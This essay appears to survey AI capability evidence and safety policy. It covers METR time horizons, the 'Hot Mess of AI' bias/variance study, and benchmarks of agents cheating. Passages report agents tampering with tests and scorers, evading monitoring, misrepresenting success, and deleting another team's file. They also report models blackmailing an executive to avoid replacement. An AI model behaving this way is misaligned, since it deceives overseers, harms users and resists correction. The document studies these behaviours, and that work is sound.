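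The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then verified the reasoning, so nobody had to trust Claude or even understand the proof.

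A checker like this also lets an unreliable system complete long arguments. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 steps and a system gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰⁰. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, the system needs about two attempts per step, or about 2,000 in all. The system still needs the mathematical ability to choose steps that advance the argument.

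Few other kinds of work have such a checker. Williams suggests the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to put software ability on a single scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first measure how long human experts need for each task. They then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. It can be written as

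P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and *k* is 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Someone with Marcus's worries will care more about the 24 minutes than about the 40 hours that someone interested in what AI can do will quote. METR considers the 99% horizon too hard to measure accurately, but expects it to grow at a similar rate.

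The exact numbers deserve caution. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, though it has since added longer ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

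Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. This undermines forecasts that treat the test scores as a measure of ordinary office work, but it doesn't undo the progress on well-defined tasks.

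### Where the models still fall short

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on the same day as Alpöge's proof and includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

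The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

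A harder test is whether AI can improve AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after pre-training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither model had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

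Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the published method during training. They still didn't fully match it, so carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult too.

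A system that can't do research alone can still speed it up. In November, according to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If coding and running experiments take 60% of a project's time, and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10 = 46% as long. That more than doubles its speed, even if AI contributes no ideas. But if the remaining 40% doesn't speed up, even infinitely fast coding and experiments could make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Whether research keeps accelerating therefore depends heavily on whether AI gains the judgment it lacks.

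### Rutherford's moonshine, and rules for acting too early or too late

People who expect a gap to last can be wrong, which raises the question of what governments should do in the meantime. Russell based his answer on the example of Ernest Rutherford. When asked whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years, Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine." Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction the next day, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, in December 1942.

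From this Russell drew a rule for acting under uncertainty:

1. Even the best experts can't predict when someone will find a missing piece.
2. Preparing for a dangerous technology takes time.
3. Preparing too early wastes some effort, while preparing too late could be fatal.
4. So people should prepare before the ability arrives.

The Riemann proof supports the first premise, since it arrived just over three months after Anthropic called the problem an unreasonable challenge. But one striking story can't show how often experts are too pessimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion energy within two decades, and there are still no commercial fusion power plants. Szilard's idea also depended on the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, which gave physicists some warning.

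Whether the third premise holds depends on the preparation. A registry of large computer clusters would do little harm if the danger never came. MIRI's proposed halt could delay new medicines for decades, so Russell's rule supports the halt only for someone who also thinks that the danger is fairly likely or that halting would do little harm. Russell used the rule to argue for research and regulation, not a worldwide ban.

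The opposite rule is that policy should wait until someone has demonstrated the danger. LeCun gave a version of it in May 2024, when he wrote that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed at least the beginning of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He compared the worry to demanding, in 1925, a way to control airliners that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by building them and fixing what went wrong, and nobody in 1925 could have written sensible rules for them.

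The comparison works if early failures are small and serious danger comes slowly. Waiting is safe if the time between a convincing demonstration and serious harm is longer than the time needed to respond. Suppose governments need three years to pass a law and set up an agency. If task horizons double every four months, they will double nine times in that period, a 512-fold increase. A system that could do an eight-hour task at the start could then do one that takes a person about two years. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, the increase would be 35-fold, to about seven weeks. These trends may not continue, but a government that relies on waiting is assuming that it won't matter if they do.

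People also have to agree on what counts as a demonstration. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026, but LeCun said he had no concerns about it. Defining the threshold in advance should help, and Anthropic has done so for AI that speeds up research. Its safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is the plausible cause.

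Even so, people still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The company said in a securities filing that it might do so imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, judging from METR's report and the policy's wording. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rule that takes effect only after danger is proven works badly when the company it applies to can withhold the proof from the public.

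### People who changed their diagnosis

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, is the clearest example of someone who changed which safety measures he favored as his beliefs about AI changed. He had thought general intelligence was 30 to 50 years away or more. By mid-2023, according to Russell, he estimated 5 to 20 years and thought companies shouldn't scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. The main change was in his view of timing, a connecting premise, and it was enough to make him want restraint.

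LeCun has revised his view of what AI lacks, but he still opposes restrictions on research. He now thinks current systems fall short mainly in the physical world. His position is consistent, because his case for open models also rested on his distrust of concentrated ownership. But he can no longer offer much reassurance by arguing that current systems can't plan, at least when the planning concerns software. He now relies more on well-built sandboxes.

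François Chollet, a French AI researcher, similarly changed his mind. He created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few colored grids. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years by drawing attention and money to language models. That December OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 76% on his test, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, and in August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to general intelligence from ten years to five. He treated the shorter timeline as a reason to do more research, designing harder tests and starting a laboratory to pursue a different approach.

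### People who changed only the remedy

Marcus kept his diagnosis of what AI lacks but went from asking for licenses to asking for a pause, largely because companies gave unreliable systems more access and Congress didn't act. Josh Hawley, who had proposed lawsuits instead of an agency, came to support both. Neither man needed to change his opinion about what language models understand. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, also moved closer to supporting restrictions on a technology when she argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025. The main change was in how much control companies proposed to give AI systems.

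Test scores are very unlikely to have caused these changes, because better scores would, if anything, have reassured someone who thought AI was too unreliable. The events that mattered were political failures and new uses of AI, which affect the premises connecting what someone thinks AI lacks to the intervention they favor.

### People who changed neither

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun in a June 2023 public debate that AI doesn't pose an existential threat. In 2025 she wrote that researchers still couldn't tell whether reasoning models really reason or rely on shortcuts, and she recommended testing them as carefully as psychologists test babies and animals. Such tests could reveal shortcuts that can't be detected from a high score alone. The Riemann proof makes it harder to doubt that AI can produce valid reasoning, but it doesn't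 show how the system found the proof.

Emily Bender's demands about training data and workers' pay hardly depend on what models can do, so a model's proof of a famous theorem gives her no reason to drop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their diagnosis and their preference for resilience. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. Much better scores would also fit his theory, since he and Narayanan expect organizations to take decades to adopt even a very capable technology. Evidence that AI had spread quickly into hospitals and power grids without careful testing would weaken their view more than AI proving another theorem.

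Eliezer Yudkowsky interpreted that month's news in the opposite way. Williams reports that Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium, and called the problem the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI. It had this status partly because of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an imaginary AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof needed no such conversion, which is evidence against the idea that the problem required a system capable of it, but little evidence about how a system that powerful would behave.

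## Do AI failures look like errors or like wrong goals?

The main diagnoses of what current AI lacks imply different patterns of failure. If today's systems are unreliable pattern-matchers, their failures should be scattered, and reliability engineering is the natural remedy. If they are capable optimizers with misspecified objectives, their failures should lean in one direction, and making them more consistent won't help.

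Researchers can rarely tell from a single failure, such as a coding agent editing its tests, whether a system made an error or pursued the wrong goal. They can learn more by giving the system the same task many times and comparing its failures.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a customer should get a refund of $100, and three agents each process the request four times.

| Agent | Refunds | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
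|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $110, $110, $110, $110 | $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | $90, $110, $90, $110 | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | $100, $100, $100, $140 | $110 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 75% |

Bias is the distance between an agent's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. Together they account for the whole average squared error:

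error = bias² + variance

Agents A and B have the same total error but need different fixes. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. With 30 answers, agent C's variance would fall from 300 to 10, while its squared bias would still be 100. Agent A wouldn't improve, because all of its error is bias.

But bias can have causes other than a wrong goal. Agent A might have learned that generous refunds earn good ratings, or it might be reading an out-of-date price list. A system with a wrong goal can also look inconsistent if researchers measure the wrong thing. For example, an agent that gets a passing score every time by cheating in different ways would look inconsistent if researchers measured its actions instead of its scores. The split between bias and variance shows how consistent failures are, but finding out why they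 happen takes further experiments.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that the fear of an AI that turns the world into paperclips assumes a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", meaning that it would consistently pursue a single goal. He pointed out that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they are a hot mess of changing objectives and self-defeating behavior. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

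Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*, since opinions about it are weak evidence. Sohl-Dickstein took part in the research, which came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model generally attempted each question at least 30 times.

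Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of error that comes from variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps picking the same wrong answer scores near 0, and one that picks different answers scores higher. For software, they recorded which tests the code passed on each attempt. If the code passes a given test with probability *p*, then

- error = 1 − *p*
- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
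- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

and the share from variance is simply *p*. A test that the code fails one time in ten therefore counts as 90% variance. A bug that the agent never manages to fix counts as pure bias, although nobody would call it a goal.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that take longer tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

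Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned to head toward the right point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

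To test one remedy, the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, as the theory predicts. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't take an irreversible action 32 times and average the results.

In a summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

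That sounds like an argument for reliability engineering, yet they recommend relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = (what the model does − what training rewarded) + (what training rewarded − what people wanted)

As models improve, variance should shrink, and so should the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded. The gap between what training rewarded and what people intended won't shrink, because a better model comes closer to whatever training rewarded. The researchers think this second gap was negligible in their study because the tasks had clear right answers. The study is therefore some evidence against the fear that AI will develop goals unrelated to its training, but it could hardly have detected the misspecified objectives that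 worry Stuart Russell.

### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, first objects to the hot mess paper's emphasis on model size. In most of the experiments that compared sizes, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3, consistency improved with size on four of five groups of questions. The paper's revised summary describes the relationship between size and consistency as mixed, which is fair.

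The critique also argues that the measure itself is flawed. A broken program that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A very capable system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost totally incoherent, though it hardly ever fails, and its rare failures are no evidence of what it does when it succeeds. One of the researchers replied that they had set out to study only how errors divide into bias and variance. He said he would still prefer such a system because, if it did pursue a wrong goal, its copies probably wouldn't all pursue the same one.

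The exchange about deception matters more for safety. The critic argued that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its errors would look like honest mistakes. The researcher answered that a system which consistently brings about an unwanted outcome would show up as bias. He is right that such an outcome counts as bias by definition, but the bias appears only if the test includes a situation in which the system acts on its real goal.

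Some commenters thought the result on length was trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. That argument is incomplete, because errors count as bias if the model always fails a hard task in the same way. A better objection is that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The pattern might then come from the questions rather than the models.

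One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency across repeated attempts, and that parts of the text had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. One commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that if AI systems became very capable before they acquired the right goals, they could usually achieve the goals they did have, so their failures should be consistent. The commenter therefore considered inconsistent failures to be evidence against that scenario, but extremely weak evidence. That seems about right for models of that generation, which were much less able to carry out long plans than today's.

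### Mistakes that raise the score

Cheating is the main evidence that some AI failures tend toward a particular outcome. Ordinary mistakes seldom help the person who makes them. A programmer's typos usually break something, and it would be strange if they kept making failed tests pass. When an agent repeatedly raises its score by breaking the rules, chance is a poor explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity exercises. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. All five models cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

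*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions reduce cheating by giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. Without a warning, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when counting honest solutions alone. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the prompts, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some warnings. Cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's infrastructure.

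That shift looks like a search for another way to reach the same goal, as the optimizer diagnosis predicts. But he audited 1,518 runs, which works out to one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts. Separating bias from variance requires knowing whether a model would cheat on the same task again, and a single run can't show that.

Estimates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly reviewers look for it. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. NIST warned that its review tool could miss cases, and that its figures describe what the tool detected rather than how a model behaves in general.

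*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker. The benchmark tests 20 models, each on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
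|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is unreliable, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

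Both diagnoses can explain these numbers. The best models may cheat less because they make fewer mistakes, or because their developers removed the rewards for cheating. An average also hides how cheating is spread across scenarios, which would help to decide between the two. Suppose a model cheats in 40% of runs. If it always cheats in ten scenarios and never in the other fifteen, none of its error comes from variance, which would suggest that particular rewards or instructions reliably produce cheating. If it cheats 40% of the time in every scenario, 60% of its error comes from variance, which would suggest something closer to chance.

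Even individual cases in the tracker are ambiguous. Faisal reports one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have overlooked the other team or pursued free space at their expense.

Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If this is right, at least some cheating is more than a narrow habit of passing a particular test.

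### Failures in ordinary use

Tests may exaggerate the problem because their designers look for it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead covers 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Ignorance of the rule can't explain those cases, although a system that only matches patterns could also state a rule and then fail to follow it.

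METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and some form of deception. METR selected the cases for this behavior, so the list is evidence that it happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

Complaints from users look messier. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2%, reward hacking in 6.0%, and test tampering in 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and users notice a deleted folder more easily than a subtly rigged test. Still, an agent usually gains nothing by deleting its user's work, so many of these cases are probably errors.

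### The blackmail experiments

Cheating at a task is still an attempt to get a good score. Anthropic's 2025 experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested for more alarming behavior. Models from several developers acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

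The blackmail was very consistent. If the right rate is zero, bias accounts for 96% of the error. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

But consistency alone doesn't show why the model acted as it did. It might have been protecting itself or its assigned goal. It might also have been completing a story whose ending the emails made obvious, which would produce equally consistent behavior.

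### Chimps, role-play and goals

The actor comparison comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They think this research repeats mistakes from the 1970s, when researchers believed they were teaching apes language.

A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and observers took this as a new phrase. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was raising another chimp, Nim, then recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", a 16-sign request for an orange, had no grammar. Nim seemed to be signing more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

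Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, not defining what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. One widely repeated anecdote was that GPT-4 had hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. People who repeated it seldom added that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing.

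They object to the blackmail experiment because the scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Anthropic's own supplementary material acknowledges. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model gets conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over dessert as over shutdown, its wavering over shutdown isn't evidence of a wish to survive.

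Summerfield and colleagues criticize only part of a study by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which models played chess against a program they couldn't beat. They object that the study counted moves as hacks when they were merely unexpected and might have been bad moves. But they accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives a later figure from the same study, in which o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly.

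No published rebuttal has become standard, but Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies. One is that a single example is enough to justify worrying about a worst case. They answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake or an attempt to cheat, and only a record of many calls can show which. This is the bias and variance test again, except that consistent errors suggest cheating only if they favor the player. If he misjudges serves on the left side no matter who benefits, he probably has poor eyesight.

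Another reply is that AI improves quickly, unlike chimps. They grant this, and accept that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control. A third reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They answer that this is a lesser danger, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. Later evidence counts against that answer. In Kouremetis's experiment, eight models still passed exercises by cheating when given the harshest warning against it.

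Anthropic's alignment team shared some of these doubts, writing in 2025 that the science of such evaluations was "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) renews the complaint about language, calling "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but also reports that recent incidents have made researchers more worried.

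Later work has answered part of the criticism. The study of 8,600 coding sessions used no invented company or affair. Kouremetis compared prompts, and Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about their grader, which provided the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had exceeded their limits during standard pre-release testing (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The tests required hacking, but nobody had designed them to tempt the agents to exceed those limits.

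There is now good evidence that agents break rules to raise their scores, and accepting it doesn't require believing that they want anything. The evidence that they have lasting goals of their own is much weaker. Blackmail in one fictional scenario shows little about what the same model would do in another.

### When one agent has both faults

A single system can both make random errors and cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes agents that made critical errors on hard-to-check tasks and cheated widely on difficult tests.

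This combination can make a reliability measure harmful. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts, cheats without detection in 10% and visibly fails in 70%. With one attempt per task, a company accepts cheated work on 10% of its tasks. If the agent retries up to ten times until the checker accepts something, and the attempts are independent, it gets a result on about 97% of tasks. One accepted result in three is still a cheat, so cheated work rises to 32% of tasks, while visible failures fall from 70% to about 3%.

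The evidence therefore strongly supports reliability engineering for long tasks, where errors vary and someone can undo them, but only if the checker is hard to fool. It also strongly supports work on objectives, at least in the modest form of fixing what training rewards. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, which suggests that developers have a lot of control over cheating. That range offers much less support for Russell's assistance games, since better tests and stricter training might explain the low rates just as well.

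The case for liability barely depends on these results, since courts can award damages whether an agent blundered or cheated.

These experiments provide the least evidence for or against strict compute controls. MIRI fears that systems far more capable than any in these studies would have goals that nobody trained into them. *The Hot Mess of AI* is slight evidence against such goals, and the blackmail results and the spread of cheating are slight evidence for them.

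### Observations that would favor one reading

The tennis example suggests a test. Researchers could record every rule an agent breaks, including violations that lower its score. Most current studies look for cheating, so they mainly count violations that raise the score. If 90 of 100 violations raised the score, they would look aimed at a higher score rather than random. If score-raising violations were no more common than random slips would produce, the pattern-matcher diagnosis would be more plausible.

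Researchers could also change what the agent gains by breaking a rule. An agent that misunderstands the rule should break it about as often when doing so earns nothing, while one that is pursuing a higher score should stop. That second agent should also find another way to raise its score when someone blocks the first. Researchers would need to run each version of the task many times to tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

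Neither test would reveal a goal unrelated to the score. Good evidence of such a goal would be an agent that repeatedly gave up reward to bring about some other outcome, such as keeping itself running, across many unrelated tasks and without any instruction or story that suggested that outcome.

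## Does the diagnosis explain the preference?

In at least some cases, beliefs about what AI lacks don't fully determine which safety measures people favor. Gary Marcus went from calling for licenses to calling for a pause without changing his diagnosis. To measure how close the link is, we would need a group of people who answered the same question at the same time, so that we could check how often those with the same diagnosis favored the same intervention.

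A closed Senate forum on December 6, 2023 comes close to testing this. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen guests, including professors, company founders, investors and heads of nonprofits. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked them what guardrails, if any, would prevent long-term harm from AI, and asked them to stop comparing AI to electricity or nuclear power. Several had already made such comparisons in their written statements. The comparison below covers every guest except Okezue Bell, the president of Fidutam.

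### Five people who feared losing control

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, blamed wrong or unknown objectives and wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, made MIRI's case for licensing, chip controls and an international agreement not to build AI smarter than people.

*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gives most of the same diagnosis. It describes three ways an AI system could end up with a harmful goal. Someone could tell the system to preserve itself above all else. Engineers could try to give it good goals and fail, because nobody knows how to do this reliably. Training could also teach it to value reward for its own sake, and a capable system might then take control from its operators to reward itself. Nobody can verify which goals such training has produced.

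His requests follow fairly directly. The developer of a potentially catastrophic system would have to show that it was safe before fully training it, which is earlier than Russell asked for. A regulator would hold a one-way off-switch, because a company might not want to turn off a dangerous but profitable system. Officials would choose which systems to examine based on computing power, and would decide whether a developer could publish a powerful model.

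Bengio then called for several democracies to fund nonprofit labs that would work on the most advanced AI, so that if one system escaped or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend against it. Bourgon would have strongly opposed this. Both men thought developers couldn't check an AI's goals, but Bengio doubted that regulation could keep every dangerous system from appearing, so he thought people would need trustworthy AI to protect them. He still warned against starting a race before anyone knew how to control the results.

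In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, also feared models that act on their own against their designers' intent. He noted that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Training them still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so he saw room for much more growth.

Kaplan described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level requires stronger evidence of safety, and the company has to pause training more powerful models if its precautions fall behind. He hoped the policy would be a prototype for regulation, but he didn't ask Congress to pass a law. Bourgon mentioned the same policy in his own statement and argued that voluntary commitments couldn't withstand the financial incentive to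 keep going.

*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) lists model autonomy as one of four catastrophic risks, along with personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said the company was writing a framework in which certain test results would trigger changes to its security, development or release plans. He said it would also keep looking for risks nobody had thought of yet, and he made no requests of Congress.

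Seven months earlier, Sam Altman had asked another group of senators for licensing, so even two people at the same company with similar worries made different requests. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a government approval process.

### Nine people with other worries

Casado (2023), of Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* that people who warned of human extinction offered little or no data. He opposed licensing and any limits on open-source AI. He argued that open code lets thousands of people look for flaws, that academics depend on it, and that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. He also thought heavy regulation would help China catch up. He dismissed the worry that nobody understands how models reach their conclusions, claiming that recent advances had "solved this problem".

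They hadn't. Kaplan, whose company does this kind of research, told the same forum that reverse engineering a neural network was a very difficult problem. Publishing a model doesn't solve the problem either, because people who download the model can't review its numbers as they would ordinary code. But Casado could admit this and keep his position, since his fears about large companies and China don't depend on anyone being able to understand a network.

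Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, agreed with him that the evidence for a coming catastrophe was poor. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". But she wanted binding rules that would require developers to test their systems, report the results, assess the effects on the public, and consult the people affected, sometimes at the expense of the developers' business interests. She pointed to harm that AI was already causing in medicine, policing, welfare and work.

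She thought the same rules would help with new dangers. Because researchers had been able to test models, they had learned that the models could help design poisons. She wanted people to be free to reject a system that failed its tests, and noted that this freedom would also be valuable to anyone worried about extinction.

Haven didn't think solving the alignment problem would be enough. A system can do exactly what its developer intends and still harm everyone else, if the developer's purpose is profit or repression. So she would want public oversight of AI even if Russell's assistance games worked perfectly.

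Three other guests doubted that AI would soon become dangerously general or that it could cause extinction:

- Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, wanted rules for applications.
- Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the think tank ITIF, compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she thought officials couldn't tell which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define artificial general intelligence, watch for it, and plan what to do if someone built it.
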